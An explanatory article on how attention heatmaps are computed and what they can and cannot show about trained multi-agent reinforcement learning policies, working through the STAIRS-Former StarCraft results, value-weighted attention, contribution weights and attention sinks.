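# Attention heatmaps as evidence of better internal representations in trained agents

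## What an attention heatmap shows about a trained agent

An attention heatmap shows a neural network's attention weights as a grid of coloured cells, usually with brighter cells for larger weights. Many networks take in a set of items and repeatedly update each one by mixing in content from the others. An attention weight is a share between 0 and 1 that measures how much one item's content contributes to another item's update.

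Researchers who train agents for games, driving or robotics often publish attention heatmaps alongside the agents' scores. They typically introduce a new method, report that the new agent wins more often than the old one, and show a map from each. If the old agent's map is nearly even and the new agent's map has a few bright cells on particular allies and opponents, they may conclude that the new agent represents the other players better. Readers need to know how the numbers in the maps are computed to judge that conclusion.

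### The agent, its allies and its opponents

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each time step, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's network to increase the expected return, which is the sum of these rewards. The trained network that turns an observation into probabilities over actions is called the policy. *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) defines it in the same terms. Some agents instead estimate the return that would follow each action, called the action's value, and take the action with the highest value. This rule is also a policy, because it assigns all the probability to one action.

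*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a common test bed with allies and opponents, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each unit in one army is a separate learning agent, and the game's built-in, hand-written AI runs the other army. An agent sees only what lies within a fixed radius. For each living unit there, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type, plus the last action if the unit is an ally. It cannot tell an ally outside this radius from a dead one. It can move, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a shorter shooting range. The default reward is based on damage and kills, with a bonus for victory, and researchers compare methods by win rate.

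Many earlier networks took in the agent's whole observation as one long vector. A transformer, the type of network behind most attention maps, takes a list of vectors, and an entity token is a vector in that list that describes one ally, opponent or object. *UPDeT* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) splits a StarCraft observation this way, with one token for the agent itself and one for every other unit. In the predator-and-prey game of *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025), an entity token holds eight numbers before the network processes it: two for position, two for velocity, and four that encode whether the entity is the agent itself, a predator, a prey or an obstacle.

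Some tokens represent something other than what the agent currently sees. *STAIRS-Former* (Jeon, Cho and Sung, 2026) adds two history tokens that carry information from earlier time steps, so each agent has eight tokens in a three-against-three battle. The policy in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) has one token per agent, and each token encodes that agent's whole observation. An ally's column therefore represents what the ally sees, not how another agent sees the ally.

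### One attention head, step by step

The standard attention calculation comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed it for machine translation. The unit that performs it is an attention head. The head multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes that token's query and computes its dot product with the key of every token, including its own. It divides each result by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$, which keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. A softmax then turns the scores into weights: the head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that all weights are positive and sum to 1. Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at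 once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The heatmap shows the softmax part. It leaves out $V$.

In this example with invented numbers, an agent sees one ally and two opponents, so there are four tokens, including its own. Each key has four entries, so the divisor is √4 = 2. The query for the agent's own token is (2, 1, 0, 1).

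| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Score after division | *e* to that power | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent itself | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| Ally | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | (0, 3) |
| Opponent 1 | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 | (2, 1) |
| Opponent 2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | (−1, 2) |

The exponentials sum to 31.19, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The first entry of the head's output is 0.09 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.64 × 2 + 0.24 × (−1), or about 1.1. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for the second entry.

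In the heatmap, these weights form one row of four cells. The first cell, for the agent itself, is dark, the ally's is almost black, opponent 1's is bright, and opponent 2's is dim. Jeon and colleagues lay out their maps the same way, with queries down the side and keys along the top. Each weight is a share of a row that always sums to 1, so one cell can brighten only if others darken. A cell's brightness also doesn't determine how much its token adds to the output, because that depends on the token's value vector too. *Contribution Weights* (2026) examines this in language models.

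The full map has three more rows, which are easy to misread. The row labelled "ally" shows how this agent's network updates its token for the ally. It does not show the ally's own attention, because the ally has its own observation and makes its own pass through the network.

### From one row to a printed map

A transformer has many attention heads. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight in parallel in each layer. Each head has its own three matrices, so two heads can give quite different rows for the same token in the same state. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats these steps on the results.

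A residual connection around each of these steps adds the step's input back to its output. Vaswani and colleagues write the result as LayerNorm(*x* + Sublayer(*x*)), where *x* is the token's input vector and LayerNorm rescales the sum. The agent's own token gave itself a weight of only 0.09 in the example, but the residual connection still carries its content to the next step, which heatmaps don't show. The addition also makes the column labels only approximately correct from the second layer onwards. If the first layer has moved the ally's health into the token for opponent 1, a large second-layer weight on "opponent 1" brings in the ally's health as well.

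The number of possible maps grows quickly with the number of layers, heads, agents and time steps. Hu and colleagues' network has two layers of three heads, so each agent produces six maps per time step, and a battle of three agents over 20 steps produces 360. Jeon and colleagues' network also has two layers but applies the first one twice, so it produces three successive maps for each head position. A printed figure shows either a selection of these maps or an average over them, and so depends on several choices.

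What an attention heatmap shows depends partly on which network it comes from. Iqbal and Sha put attention in the critic, a second network that estimates returns during training and isn't used to choose actions afterward. A heatmap from the critic shows how it combines information about the agents to make that estimate. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) puts attention heads in the policy, where they can affect the action directly.

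The choice of row matters just as much, and the right row depends on which output tokens the network uses to compute the value of each action. In the design of Hu and colleagues, the values for moving and stopping come from the agent's own output token, and the value for attacking an enemy comes from that enemy's output token. The network discards the allies' output tokens. In the last layer, the agent's own row therefore affects the values of moving and stopping but not the choice of target. The row for enemy 2 affects the value of attacking enemy 2, and the ally rows don't affect any action.

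An attention map also depends on the game state, so a map from a single time step may be typical or may be the clearest of hundreds. Averaging over many steps avoids that problem but can produce a pattern that occurred in no state. If a head gives all its weight to opponent 1 in half of the states and all of it to opponent 2 in the other half, the averaged row shows 0.5 for each. Averaging over heads or layers can blend distinct patterns in the same way. Jeon and colleagues print some maps from selected time steps and some averaged over whole episodes.

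Authors may also trim or condense the figures they print. In a task where vehicles that cannot see depend on messages from towers, Iqbal and Sha plot one vehicle's weights on the towers but leave out its weights on other vehicles. Hu and colleagues reduce a six-by-six grid to a smaller one for groups of units. Both steps make a figure easier to read, but a condensed grid no longer shows which member of a group received the weight.

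### Sharpness

When a paper describes one map as more focused than another, the property in question is sharpness, or how concentrated the attention weights are. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. For a row of $n$ weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$:

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \ln w_j, \qquad \tilde{H}=\frac{H}{\ln n}$$

Dividing a row's entropy by $\ln n$, the entropy of a row spread evenly over $n$ tokens, puts it on a scale from 0, where one token receives all the weight, to 1, where every token receives the same weight. Lower values mean sharper attention. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses this normalised entropy to study a transformer for tabular data, and *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) uses it to measure selectivity in image models. The example row has an entropy of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.39, so its normalised entropy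 is 0.68, which makes it moderately sharp.

Entropy does not depend on which token gets which weight. If the ally and opponent 1 swapped weights, the row's largest weight would be on a different unit, but its entropy would still be 0.68.

Sharpness can also change while the content of the tokens stays the same. Suppose further training doubled the agent's query to (4, 2, 0, 2) and changed nothing else. All four scores would double, the weight on opponent 1 would rise from 0.64 to 0.86, and the normalised entropy would fall to 0.33. The new row would look much sharper, but the keys and value vectors, which contain everything the head can draw on about the ally and the two opponents, would be unchanged.

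### Attention weights and internal representations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, and an internal representation is information that those activations carry. For example, if one can work out opponent 2's health from the vector for the agent's own token after the first layer, then the agent represents that health at that point. In their survey of methods, *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) place work on attention under feature importance, which covers methods for finding which parts of the input matter, and treat the study of internal representations as a separate family.

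Some facts about other players, such as an opponent's position, are easy to represent because they are in the observation. The agent has to infer others, such as an opponent's policy or goal. *TransAM* (2025) describes a network meant to represent the other agents' policies using only the controlled agent's own trajectory. A claim that one agent represents its opponents better than another could concern either kind of fact, but the inferred kind is usually more interesting because the agent can't copy it from the input.

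Attention weights control how much information moves between tokens, and the value vectors contain that information. If the weight on opponent 1 is 0.64, its value vector could carry the opponent's position and health or only its distance, and the heatmap would look the same.

An even attention map need not mean a poor representation. Suppose that four tokens each receive a weight of 0.25, and that each token's value vector has four entries and stores its unit's health in a different one. Each entry of the output is then a quarter of one unit's health. Multiplying by four recovers all four health values exactly, so the head has lost no information about health even though its attention row is as even as possible.

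Attention weights are still some evidence about representation. If a head's brightest cell follows the weakest opponent from state to state, its queries and keys must carry information about health or something correlated with it. This inference requires many states and covers only the information needed to produce the scores. It does not show whether the agent represents where that opponent is heading, or whether anything later in the network depends on it.

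A heatmap shows where attention weight goes, either for a particular head, layer and state or for an average of them. Papers use it to support a different kind of claim, about what information the agent's activations carry about its allies and opponents and whether that information helps it play better.

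## State exactly what the heatmap is supposed to prove

Jeon and colleagues use heatmaps as evidence that STAIRS-Former, the StarCraft network with two history tokens, plays better. Their paper also includes win rates and control experiments that help readers test this argument.

### The argument for STAIRS-Former

STAIRS-Former learns offline, from recordings of battles that other policies fought. Each policy trains on three battles of different sizes, then plays those battles and others it did not train on. The best earlier method for this problem was HiSSD, which learns some skills common to all the battles and others specific to one. HiSSD's transformers have a single layer and one history token.

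Jeon and colleagues plotted HiSSD's attention weights and found them nearly even, both in 3m, a battle with three Marines on each side, and in 4m, a battle not used in training. They concluded that HiSSD fails to pick out the important entities, and blamed its shallow network and a history token that keeps little from earlier steps.

STAIRS-Former changes three things. It passes the tokens through more rounds of attention. It adds a second history token, which changes only every third step and so holds older information. During training, it drops each ally or opponent token with probability 0.1, with a few exceptions, to prepare the policy for battles with different numbers of units.

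The new agent, STAIRS-Former, plays better on average than HiSSD. It won 67.4% of battles and HiSSD won 57.2%, over three sets of battles and four grades of training data, with five training runs each. On the training battles, the win rates were 77.9% and 64.8%, and on the other battles they were 64.0% and 54.7%.

To explain the gain, Jeon and colleagues follow one 3m episode. At the start, each agent gives most weight to its own token. By step 4, agents 0 and 2 have met the enemy and shifted their weight to enemy tokens, while agent 1 keeps its weight on itself and the history tokens. At step 8, all three give weight to enemies, and agents 1 and 2 also give some to agent 0, which has lost health. Jeon and colleagues write that agents 1 and 2 do this to protect agent 0. One step later, agent 0 has retreated and its weight is on the history tokens, which Jeon and colleagues interpret as deciding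 whether to counterattack or withdraw. By step 21, agent 1 is dead and the two survivors concentrate on enemy 2. HiSSD's maps stay nearly uniform throughout.

The STAIRS-Former paper concludes that HiSSD's even attention weights show an "inability to prioritize critical tokens", which causes it to miss structure in the battle. It also concludes that STAIRS-Former's weights follow the tactics visible in the replay, and that this alignment "highlights both its effectiveness and its interpretability".

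The purposes in this account come from the replay, because attention weights don't show why an agent attends to something. In a second 3m episode, agent 0 stays in the fight and dies, and the other two agents then shift weight to the history tokens, which Jeon and colleagues describe as a period of reassessment. Across the two episodes, they interpret weight on history tokens as inferring hidden information, considering a retreat, and regrouping after a loss. Each reading is plausible, but it is hard to think of a pattern that would have counted against the account. If agents 1 and 2 had given no weight to their injured ally, one could have said they were concentrating on finishing the enemy. A 2019 review of claims about Atari agents found similar problems with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to matter to a network.

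### Which agents are in the picture

The gap between the two agents on 3m depends heavily on the recordings they learned from. Expert recordings come from a strong policy, and medium recordings come from one that wins roughly half as often. A third set mixes expert and medium recordings. The fourth, medium-replay, contains the battles the medium policy fought during training.

Jeon and colleagues do not state which grade they used for the policies in the 3m figure. Their appendix implies that the policies belong to the harder of two sets of Marine battles. These are the average win rates for that set, in percent:

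| Training recordings | 3m: HiSSD | 3m: STAIRS-Former | 8 Marines against 9: HiSSD | 8 Marines against 9: STAIRS-Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99.4 | 99.4 | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Medium | 65.0 | 84.4 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Medium and expert | 88.8 | 98.8 | 26.9 | 33.1 |
| Medium-replay | 75.6 | 78.1 | 11.3 | 26.9 |

If the pictured policies learned from expert recordings, both kinds of agent win 99.4% of the time in the battle shown, so nearly uniform attention would be no handicap and there would be no difference in play for the contrast between the maps to explain. If they learned from medium recordings, the maps accompany a real gap of 19 percentage points in win rate. With medium-replay recordings, the gap is only 2.5 points, much smaller than the standard deviation of 17.1 points across STAIRS-Former's own training runs.

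The appendix also includes maps for the battle of eight Marines against nine, and Jeon and colleagues again report that STAIRS-Former picks out the critical tokens and HiSSD does not. Yet HiSSD has the higher average win rate in this battle when trained on expert recordings. That difference could be chance, since both averages vary by more than 11 points between runs, but it doesn't support the idea that the agent with the sharper map plays better. A caption giving the training data, seed and win rate of each pictured policy would remove most of this uncertainty.

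### What the control experiments add

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures how much performance drops. Removing STAIRS-Former's spatial module, which supplies the extra rounds of attention, lowers its overall win rate from 67.4% to 63.1%. The win rate is 64.6% without the temporal module and 65.4% without token dropout. With all three removed, it is 57.3%, about the same as HiSSD's.

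These results are good evidence that the parts help, but weak evidence about why. Removing the spatial module changes the attention pattern but also reduces how much processing each token receives. Jeon and colleagues print no attention maps for the reduced versions, so readers cannot check whether the maps become more even as the win rate falls.

The STAIRS-Former appendix also shows that performance can depend heavily on the training objective as well as the design of the attention layers. UPDeT, the simpler transformer on which HiSSD builds, averages 23.5% with the objective used in the main comparison and 57.3% with behaviour cloning, which rewards the network for matching the recorded actions. Changing the objective therefore adds about 34 points, compared with about 10 from all three of STAIRS-Former's additions.

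In one experiment, Jeon and colleagues tested sharpness directly by dividing the attention scores by an extra factor, the temperature $\tau$, before the softmax, so that a smaller $\tau$ gave sharper weights. They trained a baseline, whose scores match UPDeT's, at three temperatures. Averaged over all sets of battles and grades of data, it won 23.5% of battles at $\tau=1$, 25.0% at $\tau=0.5$ and 19.0% at $\tau=0.1$. Mild sharpening helped slightly, but strong sharpening hurt, and all three win rates were far below STAIRS-Former's 67.4%.

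Sharpness alone therefore does not account for the better play. Jeon and colleagues accept this and argue that attention weights must change with the situation. The experiment does not establish that claim, because it uses a different and much weaker network and changes how that network learns as well as how its maps look. A direct test would be to disturb the shifting attention weights in a trained STAIRS-Former and measure whether it plays worse.

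They also tested whether HiSSD does worse because it has only one layer. With two layers, its average win rate was 57.7%, barely different from 57.2% with one. So depth alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though it was part of their original explanation for the even maps.

### Earlier papers that used attention in this way

The practice goes back at least to MAAC, which Iqbal and Sha first released in 2018. They plotted the entropy of each attention head during training to see how much each head focused on specific agents. In the task with vehicles and towers, they also plotted one vehicle's attention weights on the four towers. Each episode randomly pairs every vehicle with one tower, and only that tower's messages are meant for it. The weight went to the paired tower and shifted to the new one when they changed the pairing.

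This is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to a replay, because the rules of the task determined the right tower before anyone looked at the attention weights. Iqbal and Sha also trained a version that gave every other agent equal weight. Learned attention clearly helped in only one of the three tasks. The equal-weight version did poorly in the tower task, where a vehicle's reward depends on one particular partner. It was competitive with the full method in a treasure-collecting task, and in a navigation task the two had nearly equal average rewards (−1.76 and −1.74).

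Later papers relied more on interpreting single episodes. *AIIR-MIX* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used attention to calculate an extra reward for each agent during training. It plotted the weights of three Zealots, a type of melee unit, over one StarCraft battle and took rises in weight as signs of cooperation. But the network sets the weights by the similarity between vectors that encode each agent's state and last action. Two Zealots that stand together and attack will tend to have similar vectors whether or not either is responding to the other. The paper assumes that agents engaged in teamwork have very similar observations and actions, so the link between weight and cooperation is partly assumed in the design.

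*Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACORM, which learns a vector describing each agent's role and trains agents with similar behaviour to have similar vectors. An attention module then weights these vectors when the system estimates the value of the team's joint action. The paper includes heatmaps of four attention heads from one battle. One head gives its largest weights to the healing unit and to injured units, which the paper calls an "injury-rescue pattern".

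Hu and colleagues also observe that agents in the same role cluster usually receive similar weights, and conclude that the module has picked up the learned roles. Some of that similarity is unavoidable, because at a given moment an agent's weight in a given head depends only on its own role vector and on terms shared by all agents. Two agents with nearly identical role vectors must therefore receive nearly identical weights, even from a head that has learned nothing useful. When they removed the whole attention module, win rates fell on three very hard maps. That result supports the module, but it does not test their interpretation of the individual cells.

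Like MAAC's critic, the attention networks in AIIR-MIX and ACORM only guide training, so none of these maps shows what information an agent used to choose an action. STAIRS-Former's maps come from the network that chooses the actions, so they are closer to the paper's intended claim.

### Five claims in one

A paper that uses a heatmap to argue that an agent has a better representation, and that it plays better as a result, makes five separate claims. It would take a different observation to refute each one.

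| Claim about the new agent | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. Its attention weight goes to the right entities. | Over many states, the entities that matter receive no more weight than the others, or no more than they did in the old agent. |
| 2. Its decisions rely on those entities. | Removing or altering them leaves its action probabilities unchanged. |
| 3. Its activations carry more information about them than the old agent's do. | A probe, a small model trained to predict a fact from activations, predicts facts about them no better from the new agent than from the old one. |
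| 4. It uses that information. | Changing the information inside the network leaves its actions unchanged. |
| 5. That use explains its better play. | It keeps its full advantage in win rate when it can no longer use the information. |

Claim 1 needs a definition of "right" that does not come from the map. In the tower task, the pairing provided one. In StarCraft, a researcher could decide beforehand that the relevant opponent is the one within shooting range that has the least health, then measure the attention weight on that opponent over thousands of states. Claim 3 needs a named fact, preferably one the agent has to infer, such as an opponent's next move.

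Each claim can be true while the next is false. Suppose that the agent faces an opponent that is almost dead:

- Weight without reliance: one head gives the opponent a weight of 0.8, but later layers ignore that head and the agent shoots whichever enemy is nearest.
- Reliance without more information: the agent shoots the weak opponent and would switch targets if it were healthy, but the old agent does the same and its activations carry the opponent's health just as accurately.
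- More information without use: a probe can predict from the new agent's activations which way the opponent will move, but the agent would take the same action whichever way that was.
- Use without better play: the agent uses the opponent's likely direction to choose where to stand, but its extra wins come from better-timed retreats that have nothing to do with this.

The network's design can cause the first of these cases. For example, a bright cell in one of the ally rows of UPDeT's last layer cannot affect the decision, however sensible it looks. The third case is also easy to imagine, because residual connections carry a token's content forward whether or not a later layer uses it.

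It is just as risky to draw conclusions from a nearly uniform map. An agent that wins 99.4% of its 3m battles almost certainly uses information about its enemies, since it has to choose which one to attack. If HiSSD's maps are nearly uniform after it has trained on expert recordings, that does not show that it cannot prioritise. The selection may happen in the value vectors, the feed-forward network or the final step that calculates a value for each attack.

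Jeon and colleagues have some evidence for claim 1 for STAIRS-Former. They find more weight on relevant tokens than in HiSSD, in both single-step and averaged maps, but they don't define relevance in advance or report a numerical comparison. Their win rates show that STAIRS-Former also plays better. Claims 2, 3 and 4 connect these two findings, but the paper doesn't test any of them. Its conclusion about effectiveness amounts to claim 5. Its conclusion about interpretability requires at least claim 2, because a map can't explain a decision that doesn't depend on the tokens it highlights.

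### What heatmaps are good for

Attention heatmaps are still useful because they take very little extra work to produce. The network computes the weights whenever it chooses an action, so a researcher only has to save them. Most tests of the later claims require extra runs of the network, labelled data or new training.

Heatmaps can also suggest what to test. In the 3m episode, agents 1 and 2 give weight to agent 0 after it has lost health. A researcher could then predict that agents 1 and 2 would move or choose targets differently if agent 0 had full health and everything else stayed the same. Without the heatmap, the researcher might not have thought to look at agent 0 at that moment. The prediction could turn out to be false, which makes it more useful than saying that the agents are protecting a friend.

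Heatmaps are probably most convincing when they reveal a gross fault. In the temperature experiment, the win rates show that strong sharpening hurts but not what went wrong. The maps show the sharpened network giving nearly all its weight to the history token at every step, even with enemies in front of it. Jeon and colleagues found a different fault when they added a second history token to UPDeT. The averaged maps showed little weight on either history token, and the average win rate barely moved, from 23.5% to 23.0%, so both indicate that the addition did very little.

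Very low attention weight is often easier to interpret than high weight. If a token gets almost no weight from the others in any head or layer, it can pass them very little through attention, unless its value vector is unusually large. An averaged map can hide a few large weights, so it helps to check the largest weights as well as the mean before concluding that the agent ignores the token.

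## Check whether a high weight means a large contribution

The raw attention map leaves out the value vectors, which also determine how much each token adds to the output. The network computes these vectors whenever it computes the weights, so researchers can save both and show the combined result.

### Weight times value

Instead of applying the layer's output matrix after joining the heads' outputs, one can first multiply each value vector by its own head's part of that matrix, which gives a projected value vector, and add everything up afterwards. The answer is the same. If $w_{ij}^{(h)}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$, and $\tilde v_j^{(h)}$ is token $j$'s projected value vector, the layer's output for token $i$ is

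$$o_i=\sum_{h}\sum_{j} w_{ij}^{(h)}\,\tilde v_j^{(h)}$$

What a token adds through one head is its attention weight times its projected value vector. Suppose a head gives an opponent a weight of 0.8 and an ally a weight of 0.2. If the opponent's projected value vector has a norm (length) of 0.1, the opponent adds a vector of length 0.08. If the ally's has a norm of 2, the ally adds a vector of length 0.4. The ally's contribution is five times as large as the opponent's, even though the opponent's cell in the heatmap is four times as bright.

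In 2020, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring $\|w_{ij}\tilde v_j\|$, often called value-weighted attention, in language models. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) summarizes their finding that frequent tokens often had high weights but small vectors, so these tokens contributed less than their weights suggested.

### Why direction matters too

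Value-weighted attention treats each contribution as an amount, but contributions are vectors and can cancel. If one token adds (0.4, 0) and another adds (−0.4, 0), both score 0.4 and together they add nothing. *Contribution Weights* therefore measures how far each token's addition points in the direction of the output:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\;w_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2}=w_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

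The angle brackets stand for a dot product. The cosine is 1 when the vector a token adds points in the same direction as the output, 0 when the two are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to 1, as attention weights do, but a single one can be negative or greater than 1.

Here are all three measures for the four-token example from the first section, treating its value vectors as already projected:

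| Token | Attention weight | Length of what it adds | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent itself | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Ally | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Opponent 1 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| Opponent 2 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

Opponent 2 has about a quarter of the attention weight but only 11% of the contribution, because its value vector, (−1, 2), partly opposes the output. The ally contributes about as much as the agent's own token, despite having roughly a third of the weight.

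To compare the measures, *Contribution Weights* ranked tokens by each measure in four language models, set the top-ranked tokens' projected values to zero, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weights were the least accurate way to identify the tokens that the predictions depended on. Including the norm improved the ranking, and including direction gave the largest further improvement. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution among tokens after the first, but only 8% for the first token.

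A low contribution weight still doesn't prove that a token is unimportant. Suppose in the ally-and-opponent example the ally adds (0.4, 0) and the opponent adds (0, 0.08). The opponent's contribution weight is only 0.04, but the opponent supplies the whole second entry of the sum. If the next layer depends mostly on that entry, the opponent matters more than the ally.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much attention in many heads regardless of its relevance, and it often adds little to the output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of the pattern and reports that in widely used language models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of heads.

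A common explanation is that softmax forces the weights in each row to sum to 1. Suppose a head has learned to pick out the weakest opponent within range, and no opponent is within range. The head can't give every token zero weight, but it can give nearly all of its weight to a token with a very small value vector, and then it adds almost nothing.

This offers another explanation for why STAIRS-Former's agents gave weight to the history tokens when away from the enemy. The history tokens may have been sinks that took up the weight whenever a head had no enemy to select, rather than a sign that an agent was considering a counterattack. The norms of the tokens' value vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

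*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured sinks in five language models. The norm of the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times that of an ordinary token's in the same head. The paper describes this as 3 to 10 times smaller, although a ratio of 0.05 is 20 times smaller. The sink's value vector also tended to point slightly away from those of the other tokens.

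A token with a small value vector can still make a large contribution if its weight is large enough. When Mudarisov and colleagues multiplied each weight by the norm of the value vector, the sink was the most frequent top contributor in about half of the heads in Gemma-7B and 60% of those in LLaMA-3.2-1B. *Contribution Weights* reports that the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B received 71% of the attention but made only 14% of the contribution. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 63% and 24%.

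Sinks can also make a map look sharp. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average entropy of the attention weights was 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it, so much of the apparent sharpness came from one token. A new agent's map may be sharper than the old agent's only because it has a stronger sink.

### When the same pattern matters

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It defined an image sink as an image token that received at least 100 times its even share of the attention and lay outside the object in question. For the seven models with strong image sinks, the table gives the sinks' share of the attention on the image, and the norm of their contribution divided by the norm of the head's whole output. The last column gives the same norm ratio for the text sink,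 usually the first token of the prompt.

| Model | Image sinks: share of attention on the image | Image sinks: size relative to output | Text sink: size relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
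| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

In the first four models, image sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output norm. This comparison somewhat overstates the mismatch, because the attention figures cover only the image, while the norm figures cover everything the head reads, including text. The value vectors give cleaner evidence. An image sink's value vector had less than a tenth of the norm of a typical image token's.

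These sinks still badly distorted the map. Before Zhang and colleagues edited the sinks' keys so that they no longer drew attention, the most-attended image token was never on the object in question. Afterwards it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model, but accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

The three Gemma-4 models are the exception. Most of their layers can attend only to a window of nearby tokens, and the text sink lies outside it. As in the other models, a few image tokens receive most of the attention on the image, but here they have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the output. The ratios above 1 mean that other tokens partly cancel what the sinks add. The attention weights alone would not show that image sinks contribute almost nothing in Qwen3-VL-8B but dominate the output in Gemma-4-12B.

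Even a dominant contribution may not carry information about the current input. Zhang and colleagues think that Gemma-4's image sinks stand in for the text sink, and a text sink can add nearly the same vector for every input. A constant vector can still affect the model's behaviour. *Contribution Weights* reports that LLaMA-3.1-8B's predictions got steadily worse as the first token's value vector was shrunk towards zero.

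Some evidence suggests that sinks also differ within a single model. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a classifier to detect false answers from how much attention each token received. The classifier relied mainly on sinks with large value vectors. They acknowledge that this finding is a correlation, but it is another reason to measure each sink before dismissing it.

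### Evidence from robot and chess policies

The results so far come from language and vision models. The closest measurements in a trained policy are in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studied one version of π0.5, a robot policy, on five simulated kitchen tasks. The policy receives images and a written instruction and produces 50 actions at a time, with one token for each action.

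The start token, the first token in the policy's input, looks like a standard sink. In one layer it received 78% of the attention, but its value vector had a norm of only 0.73, compared with 12.5 for a typical image token. Zheng and colleagues also replaced its value vector with one from a different observation, which barely changed the robot's planned actions, whereas setting the vector to zero changed them far more. The policy therefore responds to the start token's contribution, but that contribution carries almost no information about the scene in front of the robot.

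*VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) called the first and last action tokens sinks because they attracted extra attention. Zheng and colleagues found that this extra attention was small on average, at 5.4% of the attention on action tokens compared with an even share of 4%. It came from the tokens' positions in the sequence. The tokens' value vectors were of ordinary size, and each token contributed about 1.5 times as much as the average action token.

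*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applied value-weighted attention to the robot policies π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Instruction tokens contributed less than images or the robot's own state, even though the activations still encoded which object the instruction referred to. An input can therefore contribute little in the layers that produce the action and still be well represented elsewhere in the network.

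*UniMaia* (2026) looked for attention sinks in a chess policy that players can steer with written prompts. In most layers, the first token of the prompt had the largest average weight in more than 90% of cases, but in two layers it almost never did. This resembles the pattern in language models, but weights alone can't show whether the token contributes little.

None of these works measures the value vectors of ally and opponent tokens in a multi-agent game, so it is unclear how common sinks are in policies like UPDeT or STAIRS-Former. Thresholds from larger models can't be applied directly. With eight tokens, no token can receive more than eight times its even share, so none could meet the 100-fold threshold used for images. Likely candidates for sinks include history tokens and any tokens the network keeps for dead or unseen units, because sinks in other models tend to carry little information.

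### Mixing across layers

Weights and value vectors describe one layer at a time, and the column labels become less accurate as the layers mix the tokens' contents.

In this invented example, the policy has two layers and chooses its action from the agent's own output token:

| Row | Weight on agent | Weight on ally | Weight on opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, agent | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, ally | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
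| Layer 1, opponent | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, agent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The decision may depend mainly on the ally, even though the last row gives the opponent the most weight, because the first layer built 70% of the opponent's new token from the ally. If we ignore residual connections for now and assume that all value vectors pass on information equally well, the ally's share of the final token is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.65, and the opponent's is 0.18.

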